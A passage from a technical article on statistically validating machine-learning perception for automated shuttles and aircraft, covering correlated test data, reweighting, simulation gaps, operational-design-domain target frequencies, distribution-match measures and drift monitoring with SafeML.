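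1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, drawn from 100 clips of 100 frames each, with a correlation of 0.2 between frames within each clip. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the test set gives as much information as about 480 independent frames. If the observed failure rate is 4.5%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.4%. A team that overlooked the correlation would report 4.1% to 4.9%.

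Labelling more frames from the same clips adds little, because 100 clips with this correlation are never worth more than 100 / 0.2 = 500 independent frames. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's ratings of language models, derives the same kind of limit for a single group of related judgments. If the team instead labelled only ten frames from each clip, those 1,000 frames would be worth about 360 independent ones, which is three-quarters of the information for a tenth of the labelling. The team would do better to spend the money saved on new clips.

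The correlation depends on the cause of the failures. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception in automated cars, describes a component that misjudges the position of an oncoming car several times in a row. The errors can count as independent if rain or snow causes them, but if the cause is the car's reflective surface, the problem continues in every frame. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports that the same 1,000 rows of document data were worth about 217 independent rows for one statistical question and about 621 for another. A team should therefore estimate the correlation separately for each cell and each kind of failure. The same paper warns that the effective number is an approximation for the variance, not an exact substitute for n in a guarantee. For the test that allows no failures, the cautious choice is to use one random frame from each of 2,995 unrelated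 clips.

Clips can also depend on each other. Suppose the 1,000 rainy-night pedestrians in a proportional set come from four wet nights, 250 from each, and the correlation between two pedestrians from the same night is only 0.02. The design effect is still about 6, so the set is equivalent to 167 independent pedestrians. A team that wants 2,500 rainy-night pedestrians for an even set will be tempted to film more on those same four nights, which would largely remove the advantage shown in the table above.

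### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot supply a result for a cell without data. If the even test set lacked rainy nights, the other three cells would contribute 3.0 percentage points to the overall failure rate and the missing cell could contribute anything from 0 to 10, so the overall rate would lie between 3% and 13%. A team could rescale the three remaining shares to add up to 100%, which gives 3.3%, but this assumes that the detector does as well on rainy nights as on the average of the rest. Wiesbrock requires test data for every cell that has a non-negligible share of operation before a team translates results from one distribution to another.

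A nearly empty cell is more misleading because the calculation still produces a number. If the detector misses 15% of pedestrians on rainy nights and the test set contains only five of them, it has a 44% chance of finding all five. The team would then enter zero for both the cell's failure rate and its variance, so the result would look precise when it is most likely to be wrong. Wiesbrock mentions that reweighting changes the significance of a result and that the team has to recalculate it, but an ordinary recalculation from the observed rates repeats this error. The team can avoid it by requiring a minimum number of items per cell or by using an upper confidence bound for each cell.

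The other failure occurs when the items in a cell are untypical of operation. In the earlier example with drops on the lens, the miss rate on rainy nights was 12% in the test but 22% in use. Even with correct weights and the other cells unchanged, the test gives an overall miss rate of 4.2%, when the rate in use is 5.2%. If somebody recorded the state of the lens, reweighting by it would close the gap.

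Over-collection makes untypical items more likely. A team that needs many more rainy nights than randomly chosen trips provide has to organise special drives, buy old footage or stage scenes, and each of these sources has its own peculiarities. The shuttle team could use random trips as the core of its test set, add special recordings for the cells that are too small, and compare the two kinds of recording within each cell. If the detector misses 15% of pedestrians on ordinary rainy nights and 8% on the special drives, pooling the two sets of results would be a mistake.

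### What simulated data can add

When a team has too few recordings, or making them is too dangerous, it may use computer-generated images. Wiesbrock expects that obtaining the labelled data for a statistically significant test will take a lot of time, and recommends combining his method with simulation. A simulator can place a person on the road in rain and darkness as often as the team likes. It can also isolate the effect of rain by showing the same scene with and without it, which is hardly possible with recordings.

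Recent work supports some uses of such images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reviews a study by van Breugel and colleagues in which artificial test data improved performance estimates for small groups. It also cites evidence that simulated environments reproduce many performance trends from real tests. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes experiments with 9,726 simulated scenarios, followed by a limited number of trials with a physical vehicle. Perception also got worse in the physical trials, as the researchers expected from the simulations.

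A simulator can correctly identify rain at night as the worst condition and still get the miss rate wrong. If it puts that rate at 9% instead of 15%, the overall estimate comes out at 3.9% instead of 4.5%. Simulating a million pedestrians would only make the estimate of 9% more precise. The sample-size formulas account for random error, not for the difference between rendered and real images. A simulator also cannot show how often each condition occurs in operation, because it draws scenes from whatever distribution the engineers gave it.

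The gap between simulation and reality has to be measured for each simulator and each component. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists 105 studies of this gap for perception, 56 of them on cameras alone. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) finds no standard benchmark for whether synthetic data are representative, and warns that real and generated data can have similar summary statistics but very different distributions. For simulated rain, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) raises two questions, whether the team can measure the gap to real rain and whether the gap changes the conclusions of the test. The second question is more useful for acceptance, because a detector may miss the same pedestrians in simulated rain as in real rain even if the simulated puddles look unrealistic.

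Paired real and synthetic images show directly whether a network responds to both in the same way. Virtual KITTI 2 provides such pairs by recreating drives from the KITTI data set frame by frame, with the same camera path. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses them to examine three fixed networks, which estimate a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Similar outputs on both images of a pair are reassuring but not sufficient. *C-DFF* (2026) compares which parts of the scene determine a network's output and finds differences between the real and synthetic versions. If a network gives the right answer in a simulator for a different reason than on real images, its simulated and real behaviour may differ in rare situations, for which there is no real image to compare.

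A team can also use pairs to correct a simulated result. Fogliato and colleagues describe a *difference estimator*, which starts from easily obtained predictions for many items and adds the average error of those predictions, measured on a few labelled items. A simulator can supply the predictions. In an invented example, the shuttle team simulates 20,000 pedestrians on rainy nights, and the detector misses 9%. The team also recreates in the simulator 400 independent real pedestrians who are typical of rainy nights. The detector misses 60 of the real pedestrians and 36 of the simulated versions, including 32 pairs in which it misses both. The real miss rate is 6 percentage points higher, so the corrected estimate is 9% + 6% = 15%.

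Its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the 400 real pedestrians alone. Without a simulator, the team would need about 650 real pedestrians to reach 1.4 points, so the 20,000 simulated ones replace about 250 real ones. They would replace more if the detector's real and simulated failures occurred on the same pairs more often. With the simulated pedestrians alone, the team would have reported 9%.

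## Where the target frequencies come from and how closely data must match them

Reweighting gives the right failure rate only if the shares are right. Suppose the shuttle team enters a 10% share for rainy nights when the true share is 20%, and the other three cells keep their relative sizes. The calculation still gives 4.5%, but the detector fails on 5.7% of inputs in use. Testing more pedestrians doesn't help, because the error is in the weights.

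Test data may differ from the target distribution, and a team can measure this difference because it has both. The target distribution may also differ from actual operation, which is much harder to detect before the system is in use.

### Sources of the shares and their biases

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), ranks the possible sources of target frequencies. For each parameter of the operational design domain (ODD), engineers first look for representative data from real operation. If they find none, they turn to a representative reference simulation, then to a physically motivated assumption such as a uniform or normal distribution, and finally to expert knowledge or an existing standard. If all of these fail, they mark the parameter as undefined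 and investigate further. They also record the reason for each choice so that an assessor can trace it.

*Operating records* should be the first choice because they show which conditions occur together. Christensen and colleagues name this as an advantage of deriving an ODD from data, along with being able to update the ODD when new data arrive. But a new product has no records of its own. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) suggests a rough estimate from similar products and market research, and says that knowing the exact frequencies before release is difficult or even impossible. Records from a similar shuttle reflect that shuttle's route and timetable, and records from test drives reflect when and where the test drivers chose to go.

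Counts from a detector's log are also biased, because they always underrepresent the conditions in which the detector does worst. Suppose an earlier shuttle logged the pedestrians its detector found, and the detector had the failure rates of the running example. It found 98% of pedestrians on fine days but only 85% on rainy nights, so rainy nights make up 8.9% of the log instead of 10%. The distortion is small here, and people can correct it by watching a random sample of the video.

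*Weather and traffic statistics* cover many years and do not depend on the habits of test drivers. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Hiller and colleagues that compares recorded drives with map data, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. Accident databases need particular care because they show where people were hurt, and so overrepresent dangerous conditions compared with ordinary traffic.

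Public statistics also include conditions in which the system does not operate. ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real-world conditions that a system may encounter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count only the overlap of the two. If it rains in 28% of all hours, and snow or fog keeps the shuttle parked in another 7%, rain makes up 28/93, or 30%, of the hours in which the shuttle can run. That 30% is a share of hours, not of pedestrians, many of whom stay at home when it rains. Weather records and traffic counts kept by different offices may not show how many people are out on a wet night.

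*Simulation* can help engineers work out the consequences of facts they already know, but it cannot reveal how often it rains. If engineers know how densely aircraft fly and at what speeds, a simulator can calculate how often two aircraft come within a given distance. Errors in the density and speeds carry over into the result.

*Physical assumptions* range from exact to doubtful. The team can calculate the share of darkness from the timetable and the position of the sun. The result will be more accurate than a log of three summer weeks, although the DLR order puts the log first if the team considers it representative. It is less certain that an aircraft's vertical speed follows a normal distribution. Stefani and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that aircraft mostly climb or descend at steady rates and seldom at extreme ones. In their data, however, aircraft avoiding a collision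 follow commands such as "climb" or "strong climb", so their vertical speeds tend to cluster around a few values.

*Experts* can supply information that no archive contains. In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a specialist says that most operation takes place on highways during the day. The engineers then translate this into percentages that add up to 100%. Experts who can't give a number can give a range. Where nobody knows anything, the paper proposes equal shares for all cells. Equal shares aren't neutral, because they depend on how the team has divided the environment. With the four cells of the running example, rainy nights get 25%. If the team splits rainy nights into light and heavy rain, they take up two cells out of five, or 40%.

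### Three measures of match

Once a target exists, the team can compare it with the shares in its data. Stefani and colleagues examine three measures. Let p be the target share of a cell, q its share of the data and n the number of items:

χ² = n × sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

D = sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

V = √(χ² / n)

The first is *chi-squared* (χ²), the basis of a significance test. Data drawn at random from the target distribution will differ from it a little by chance, but with four cells, χ² exceeds 7.8 in only 5% of such samples. A team that finds a larger value concludes that the data do not come from the target distribution.

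The second, D, is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from information theory. It is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when the target assigns a share to a cell that is almost absent from the data. It would be infinite for an empty cell, so Stefani and colleagues replace each empty share with one in a million before calculating D.

The third, *Cramér's V*, adjusts chi-squared for the number of items, so it measures the size of a mismatch rather than the strength of the evidence for it.

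For a continuous parameter such as altitude, the cells are intervals of its range, called *bins*. *Bin coverage* is the percentage of bins that contain at least one data point.

The three measures can lead to very different conclusions. For example, a test set might have 39.5% fine days and 10.5% rainy nights instead of the specified 40% and 10%, with the other two cells as specified. If the team simply counts failures, the mismatch changes the overall failure rate by less than 0.07 percentage points. With 12,000 items, χ² is 3.75 and the set passes, but with 1.97 million items in the same proportions, χ² is 616 and the set fails by a wide margin. V is 0.018 at both sizes.

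That was the situation at DLR, where the chi-squared test rejected every parameter in 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters between two aircraft. To find the cause, Stefani and colleagues examined the time until the two aircraft are closest, which they knew to be almost uniformly distributed. The test rejected the data for every number of bins they tried, and more bins made the result worse. The test was also unreliable for these data because it assumes independent items, whereas successive rows of one encounter depend on each other.

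When a data set is small, the test can accept large deviations from the target frequencies. A set of 100 pedestrians with 50 on fine days, 26 on fine nights, 18 on rainy days and 6 on rainy nights gives a χ² of 4.8 and passes. Its simple failure rate would be 3.8% instead of 4.5%, a much larger error than in the set of 1.97 million items that the test rejects.

An earlier, smaller aviation project ran into the same weakness. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents the results of this 2023 collaboration with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project compared the durations of individual flight phases with bell-shaped target distributions from the ODD. It relied mainly on the chi-squared test, supplemented by three others, and gave a pass or fail verdict. Its participants reported that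 the tests may reject data that match the target by eye. Changing the significance level changed the verdict but needed its own justification, and small or empty bins in the limited data set made the test less reliable. ForMuLA had trouble with too few data and DLR with too many because significance tests show whether a team can detect a difference, while a safety argument depends on whether the difference matters.

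The small-sample problem also affects V, but less severely. Even a perfect random sample of n items in k bins has a V of about √((k − 1) / n) by chance. With 100 bins and 1,000 items, this is 0.31, which is "poor" on the DLR scale.

D and V can also disagree with each other. The table applies them to the running example, with the DLR ratings in brackets. The last column gives the failure rate that the team would get by simply counting failures:

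| Composition of the test set (fine day / fine night / rainy day / rainy night) | D | V | Simple failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: 40 / 30 / 20 / 10% | 0 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Even: 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 0.11 (good) | 0.55 (fail) | 6.5% |
| Development data: 80 / 10 / 8 / 2% | 0.40 (poor) | 0.82 (fail) | 2.7% |
| No rainy nights: 30 / 40 / 30 / 0% | 1.10 (fail) | 0.46 (fail) | 3.7% |

V is highly sensitive to excess data in a rare cell, which is why the even set fails, while D is highly sensitive to a shortage. D is the more useful warning for a team that reweights its results, because reweighting fully corrects the even set but cannot correct for an empty cell.

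### The altitude result

The DLR data come from earlier tests of a vertical and a horizontal collision-avoidance system, the same two types that Christensen and colleagues used. Nobody had collected the data to represent real air traffic. Because suitable operating data would have taken too long to obtain, Stefani and colleagues set the targets by expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, the last steps of their own ranking. Six of the eight results are:

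| Parameter | Assumed target | Bin coverage | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach (climb or descend) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
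| Bearing of the other aircraft | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |

Data can have high coverage and still match the target poorly, as relative altitude shows. The data fill most of the bins between −2,800 and +2,800 feet. (The decimals in the coverage figures are puzzling, since a share of 100 bins should be a whole percentage.) But most rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the assumed bell curve is much broader. The largest contributions to D come from the regions between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet on either side of zero, where the target calls for far more data than there are.

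Stefani and colleagues attribute the milder V to the empty bins. An empty bin with a target share of 1% adds 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001), or 0.09, to D. Six such bins are enough for a "fail", but they would add only 0.06 to the square of V. Their contribution to D depends on the convention of replacing a zero share with one in a million.

This is correct, but a second reason seems more important. The printed values of V do not fit the formula. In their discussion, Stefani and colleagues describe V as chi-squared divided by the sample size and by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of bins minus one. With 100 bins, this makes V about ten times smaller than the formula does. The results for distance to the other aircraft provide a check, because D is roughly half the square of V when the mismatch is small. The D of 0.0236 implies a V of about 0.22, but the study prints 0.0212. By the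 formula, the V for altitude would be about 0.1682 × √99 = 1.67, which is a clear "fail" and removes the disagreement.

EASA prescribes no numbers for these ratings. Stefani and colleagues set their own, which they describe as engineering guidance. They rate D as "excellent" below 0.05, "good" up to 0.15 and a "fail" from 0.50. For V, the corresponding limits are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The scale for V refines conventions from a textbook on statistics for the behavioural sciences. The two scales can rate the same data differently. A D just below 0.05 is "excellent" but implies a V of about 0.3, the border between "moderate" and "poor".

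The study's final rule first requires every bin to contain at least one data point. Altitude fails at this step, before engineers compare D with V and check whether both measures are "good" or better. The requirement is strict for small samples, since even a perfectly drawn test set for the shuttle may contain nobody lying on the road. It is lenient for large ones, since one row among 1.97 million is enough for a bin to pass. Stefani and colleagues plan to replace this requirement with a minimum number of items per bin.

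A more serious doubt is whether the target itself is right. Stefani and colleagues concede that realistic encounters mostly involve small altitude differences, and that the data received a "fail" partly because the target was a broad bell curve. An engineer who followed the rating would add encounters with altitude differences of 1,500 feet until the data matched the target, which might make the data less like real traffic. The uniform target for bearing is also questionable, because the two aircraft fly at almost the same speed and can hardly be on a collision course unless each is ahead of the other's wings.

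The "excellent" result for time has a similar weakness. Stefani and colleagues justify a uniform target by noting that the time to closest approach falls steadily, so recording at a fixed rate produces about the same number of rows for each second. The simulation recorded its rows in much the same way. Because the data and the target are based on the same reasoning, they would agree even if real encounters were quite different.

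The MLEAP Consortium also worked with collision-avoidance data, images and recorded speech, but the methods produced nothing helpful for the images and speech. It concluded that no method is expressive enough to be used alone. Stefani and colleagues also want several measures used together, although using two measures will not correct the error if both have the same wrong target.

### A tolerance based on the failure rate

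Neither scale takes account of what the detector does in each cell. A team that wants to count failures without reweighting can derive its tolerance from the error it is willing to accept. The *total variation distance*, one of two measures used by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, is suited to this:

T = ½ × sum of |qᵢ − pᵢ|

T is the share of the data that would have to move to other cells to match the target. For the set without rainy nights, it is 0.20. The same T can correspond to very different changes in the overall failure rate. Moving 5% of the items from one cell to another gives a T of 0.05, but the failure rate rises by 0.65 percentage points if they move from fine days to rainy nights and by only 0.05 percentage points if they move from fine nights to rainy days.

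In the worst case, all the misplaced items move from the cell with the lowest failure rate to the one with the highest, or the reverse. The error therefore cannot exceed

T × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate)

In the running example, the failure rates range from 2% to 15%. To keep the error below 0.2 percentage points whatever the pattern of the mismatch, T must be at most 0.2/13, or 0.015. If the detector did equally well in all cells, no mismatch would cause an error. The true highest failure rate is unknown before the test, so the team can use the highest rate it considers possible.

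### What checks of single attributes miss

Stefani and colleagues compare one parameter at a time. The distribution of all parameters together is outside the scope of their study. The set without rainy nights shows what can slip through:

| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Rain | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The totals are the same as in the DENSO table. Weather matches its target exactly and so does time of day, and all three measures are zero for both. Yet the most dangerous cell is missing, and the simple failure rate is

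30% × 2% + 40% × 4% + 30% × 5% = 3.7%

instead of 4.5%. Applied to the four cells, the measures do notice: D is 1.10 and V is 0.46.

With the totals fixed, the overall failure rate depends only on the share r of rainy nights:

R = 3.7% + 8% × r / (100%)

For r between 0% and 30%, the range the totals allow, R runs from 3.7% to 6.1%. The 8% comes from the interaction of rain and darkness. If their effects simply added up, the failure rate on rainy nights would be 7% instead of 15%. R would then not depend on r, and checking weather and time separately would be enough. A team can therefore limit its joint checks to conditions that may make each other worse, but it needs a reason to believe that the others don't.

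The second half of the DLR procedure checks whether the required combinations are present. It would reject a set without rainy nights, but a single item from each combination is enough to pass. For example, a set of 12,000 pedestrians could have 3,601 on fine days, 4,799 on fine nights, 3,599 on rainy days and one on a rainy night. Its totals for weather and time of day match their targets exactly and its pairwise coverage is complete, but its simple failure rate is still 3.7%. To catch this, the team has to compare each combination's share of the set with its target, and the targets must come from a source that records the conditions together.

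Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare combinations of five factors with two values each, which gives 32 cells. They specify that road type affects weather and speed, and that time of day affects traffic. Where the dependencies are poorly understood, they recommend calculating how much the result changes if the factors are not independent. Assuming independence makes little difference in the DENSO example, where it would give 12% rainy nights and a failure rate of 4.7%.

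### How uncertain shares affect the result

Suppose the team knows only that rainy nights make up between 5% and 20% of operation. If the other cells keep their relative shares, their combined failure rate is 3.0/0.9, or 3.33%, and the overall rate lies between

95% × 3.33% + 5% × 15% = 3.9%

and

80% × 3.33% + 20% × 15% = 5.7%.

By comparison, a proportional test of 10,000 independent items has an uncertainty of about ±0.4 points. The uncertainty about one share is more than twice as large, and adding test items will not reduce it.

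A team can face a range this wide even when it has some data. If a log contains 100 independently chosen pedestrians, ten of them on rainy nights, the 95% confidence interval for the rainy-night share runs from about 5% to 18%. Narrowing it to one percentage point in either direction takes about 3,500 pedestrians, and more if many come from the same few nights. These records take less work to collect than test items, because each needs only a time, a place and the weather, and nobody has to check what the detector did.

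*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) argues that a reliability assessment should model the frequencies of use explicitly. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues goes further and makes the uncertainty about them part of the result. It has three steps:

1. The team states the share y that it expects for each cell before seeing any records, and how many observations this belief is worth, n₀. It gives n₀ as a range, because nobody can justify a single value.
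2. It combines the belief with records from operation. If m of M recorded items fall in a cell, the new estimate of its share is (n₀ × y + m) / (n₀ + M).
3. It calculates the distance between the test set and these estimates at both ends of the range for n₀. The result is an interval.

For the shuttle, suppose the expected share of rainy nights is 10% and n₀ lies between 5 and 20. If 5 of 20 recorded pedestrians were out on a rainy night, the estimated share lies between 17.5% and 22%, and the overall failure rate between 5.4% and 5.9%. With 500 of 2,000 pedestrians, the estimated share lies between 24.9% and 25.0%, because the records outweigh the prior belief. A wide interval is a sign that the team needs more records.

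The interval of 17.5% to 22% covers only uncertainty about the initial belief. The small sample of twenty pedestrians adds more uncertainty, and at the upper estimate of 22%, the share has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Reporting the interval as the full uncertainty would therefore greatly understate it. The method gives a complete probability distribution for each share, but the published example uses only its average.

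The 1,600 test scenarios in that example also deliberately over-represent difficult conditions. Adverse weather, for instance, has 1.4 times its normal weight. By the weights given in the paper, this moves roughly a tenth of the scenarios into other cells. Yet the reported distance from operation is at most 0.0045, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the set highly representative. The distance appears to be so small because the counts of the test scenarios also serve as the records of operation in step 2. The initial belief, worth at most 20 observations, has almost no influence against 1,600, so the calculation largely compares the test set with itself. The paper leaves the dependence between the test set and the operating records to future work. Until that is resolved, a team that uses the method needs operating records that were not used to build the test set.

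*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems of several language models, does not state an expected share for each cell, on the grounds that a single initial belief about usage is hard to defend when the log is short. It fixes only the weight of the belief, s, and allows any initial shares. For a cell with m of the M records, the standard model it follows gives a range from m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s). For 10 rainy nights among 100 records and an s of 2, this is 9.8% to 11.8%, again much narrower than the confidence interval of 5% to 18%. The framework then combines the failure probability in each cell with these uncertain shares.

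### Requirements for a range of distributions

If the shares are uncertain, the requirement can cover a range of them. The National Academies propose public data sets for research on safety-critical machine learning, in which a task is divided into scenarios, each labeled with the severity of its potential harm. Developers would also receive a range of probability distributions over the scenarios. They would have to train a component whose risk, meaning harm times probability, stays below a set tolerance for every distribution in the range. The proposal concerns training, but a team can write an acceptance test in the same way.

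Suppose the shuttle's detector may fail on at most 5% of inputs overall. If rainy nights make up 10% of inputs, it fails on 4.5% and meets the requirement. If their share could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, it does not meet the requirement, because the failure rate at 20% is 5.7%. The team only needs to check the ends of the range, or its corners if several shares are uncertain, because the overall rate changes linearly with the shares and so is highest at one of those points.

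By the same calculation, the detector would meet the limit if its failure rate on rainy nights fell from 15% to 11.6%. It would also meet the limit unchanged if better records showed that rainy nights make up no more than 14% of operation, or if the operator cancelled enough late trips in the rain to keep rainy nights below that share.

With the weights used earlier, the detector causes 74 units of harm per 1,000 inputs if rainy nights make up 5% of them, 102 at 10%, and 157 at 20%. Harm more than doubles across this range, while the failure rate rises by less than half, because failures do the most harm on rainy nights, the cell whose share is uncertain. The team should therefore spend most of its effort estimating the shares of dangerous cells, even when those shares are small.

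The width of the range is a matter of judgment. If it includes every conceivable distribution, operation could consist entirely of rainy nights, so the detector would have to meet the 5% limit within that cell. The same applies to every other cell, so the requirement becomes a limit for each cell regardless of the shares, as in the DENSO proposal, except that every cell has the same limit. This protects against any error in the shares, but it may reject a detector that would do well in every situation the shuttle is likely to meet.

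The National Academies see a similar drawback in training a single model to cope with every distribution. Such a model may be extremely conservative and therefore perform poorly. They suggest research on methods that adapt during operation, for example by switching between several models. A shuttle could use one detector by day and another on rainy nights. The team would then have to test each detector in its assigned conditions, and test whether the shuttle recognises those conditions in time to switch.

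## How long test data remain valid once the system is in use

A test set reflects the operating conditions the team expected before release. Those conditions can change afterwards, for example when the operator changes the timetable, a mechanic fits a new camera, or the city replaces its street lamps. Kuwajima and colleagues observe that operational data tend to move away from the test data over time, which engineers call *drift*, and that this makes a model perform worse. They want teams to keep comparing the two while the system is in use, and to update the model continuously or at least detect the deviation.

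### Comparing operation with the specification

The comparison can use the same cells and measures of match as before release, but with service records instead of test data. The shuttle logs the time, place and weather for each pedestrian it meets, and every month the team calculates the share of pedestrians in each cell.

The specified shares cover a whole year, so a single month will rarely match them. If rainy nights make up 18% of a normal November and 4% of a normal June, neither figure indicates drift. The team should compare November with earlier Novembers, or combine the last twelve months. Shares also vary by chance. To have an 80% probability of noticing a share rise from 10% to 16%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 225 independent pedestrians. The shuttle may meet that many in one evening, but all in the same weather, so the team needs records from many days.

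The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | Example | Old test results | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shares of known cells | The operator adds late-evening trips | Still valid within each cell | Reweight them |
| The inputs within a cell | The shuttle gets a new camera | No longer valid for the cells affected | Collect new data for those cells |
| A situation missing from the specification | A street floods | None exist | Extend the specification or restrict use |

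Suppose the late trips change the shares to 32% fine days, 36% fine nights, 16% rainy days and 16% rainy nights. Reweighting the old results raises the overall failure rate from 4.5% to 5.3%. If the limit is 5%, the detector no longer meets it, and the team has learned this without testing any new images. The calculation assumes that people on the street at midnight are like those the team filmed at seven in the evening. If more of them wear dark clothes or walk in the road, the inputs within the cells have changed too. The team should label some recordings from the new trips before it relies on the old results.

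A new camera alters the images in all four cells but not the weather or the timetable, so comparing the cells' shares will not detect the change. The team has to know about the replacement and retest. It can mount the old and new cameras side by side for a few weeks so that both record the same pedestrians and any difference in the miss rate comes from the camera. Other changes affect only some cells. Switching to white LED street lamps, for example, changes the images at night but leaves the daytime results valid.

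The flooded street is harder to handle because the shuttle's specification defines rain by its intensity and has no attribute for standing water. The team can add water depth to the specification, decide what the shuttle must do at each depth, and collect data to match. Until then, the team has to keep the shuttle off streets that may flood.

### How SafeML compares trusted and recent data

A comparison of shares can only use attributes that somebody chose. *SafeML*, a method that Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares the model's inputs directly. It uses the *empirical cumulative distribution function* (ECDF) of a feature, which gives the share of items whose value is at most x:

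F(x) = (number of items with a value of at most x) / (number of all items)

For a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a class such as "stop sign", the method works as follows:

1. During development, engineers take a trusted data set with correct labels, train the model on it, and store the ECDF of every feature for every class.
2. In operation, a buffer collects recent inputs. Their true classes are unknown, so the software sorts them by the classes the model assigned.
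3. The software calculates the same ECDFs for the buffer and measures their distance from the stored ones.
4. It draws repeated random samples from the data to check whether chance could explain the distance.
5. If the distance is below a threshold, the system relies on the model. If it is slightly above, the system collects more inputs. If it is far above, the system takes another action, such as handing over to a human operator.

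One common distance is the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* distance, the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = largest value of |F(x) for trusted data − F(x) for the buffer|

For example, suppose 12% of the trusted images of stop signs have a brightness of at most 20 on a scale of 100, but 45% of those in the buffer do. If that is the largest gap at any brightness, D is 0.33. The *Wasserstein* distance instead measures the area between the curves, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

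### Choosing the buffer and the threshold

In the original method, the user had to choose both the buffer size and the threshold. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to set them. It tested this approach in the CARLA driving simulator, with classifiers trained on data from a simulated car driven in a safe, moderate or dangerous style.

They chose the buffer size using a *power analysis*, which calculates how many items a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The largest number needed for any driving style was 91. They multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.3 and used 120 frames, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second.

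To set the threshold, the researchers ran the classifier on test data and measured how far the misclassified items lay from a sample of the training data. With three kinds of classifier, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was three to four times as large for misclassified items as for correctly classified ones. The researchers used the average distance of the misclassified items as the starting threshold, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and recorded how many correct and false alarms each setting produced.

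This gave usable settings for most of the tested distances when the car drove in the moderate style. The ratio of correct to false alarms was much worse in the dangerous style.

The other experiment used a collection of German traffic signs. The network recognised 99.73% of them, which left too few errors to study, so Farhad and colleagues treated one class of sign as outside the network's scope. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and a suitable threshold then completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. Most of the errors came from the excluded class, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can detect a kind of sign the network has never seen. Changes such as dirt or a new camera would be a harder test of the method.

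The CARLA experiment was also easier than real operation. An alarm counted as correct only if the classifier was wrong on all 120 frames, and as false if it was right on 80% of them. Batches in between did not count, although a detector whose failure rate doubles from 4.5% to 9% would still be far from failing on all 120 frames. The power analysis also assumes independent items. If the correlation between frames were 0.2, as in the earlier example of video clips, 120 successive frames would be equivalent to about five independent ones. Waiting for more frames delays the alarm, and a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in four seconds.

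Researchers have since extended SafeML to time series and to models that predict numbers, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025). Another version measures distances between features in a network's last layer. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005, on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts SafeML to quantum machine learning, mentions automatic ways to adjust the threshold but lists threshold tuning as a challenge.

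### Recognising whether conditions lie inside the ODD

SafeML can detect that inputs have become unusual, but cannot identify whether the cause is snow, dirt or a new bus shelter. A vehicle that must not drive in snow has to be able to recognise it. In May 2026, researchers led by Volkswagen tested whether general models that process both images and text could do this without special training. Their test set, described in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, contains 2,320 public images, ten for each of 232 concepts such as road markings, signs and types of weather.

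GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. When it received all 232 concepts in one list, it recognised the main concept in 40% of the images. The best method split the task among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, and told each to reason step by step. This method raised the figure to 73% but used about 25,000 tokens (units of text) per image. The figure was only 22% when the model was asked to identify the type of road first, and then only concepts that suit that road, because a mistake in the first step carried over into the second.

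With the best instructions, four models achieved these results:

| Model | All concepts recognised | Weather concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% |

All four models are older, and current ones may do better. But the researchers chose images that show each concept clearly, mostly by day, so the results give little evidence about performance on rainy nights. Each image had only one label, so the researchers could count missed concepts but not false alarms.

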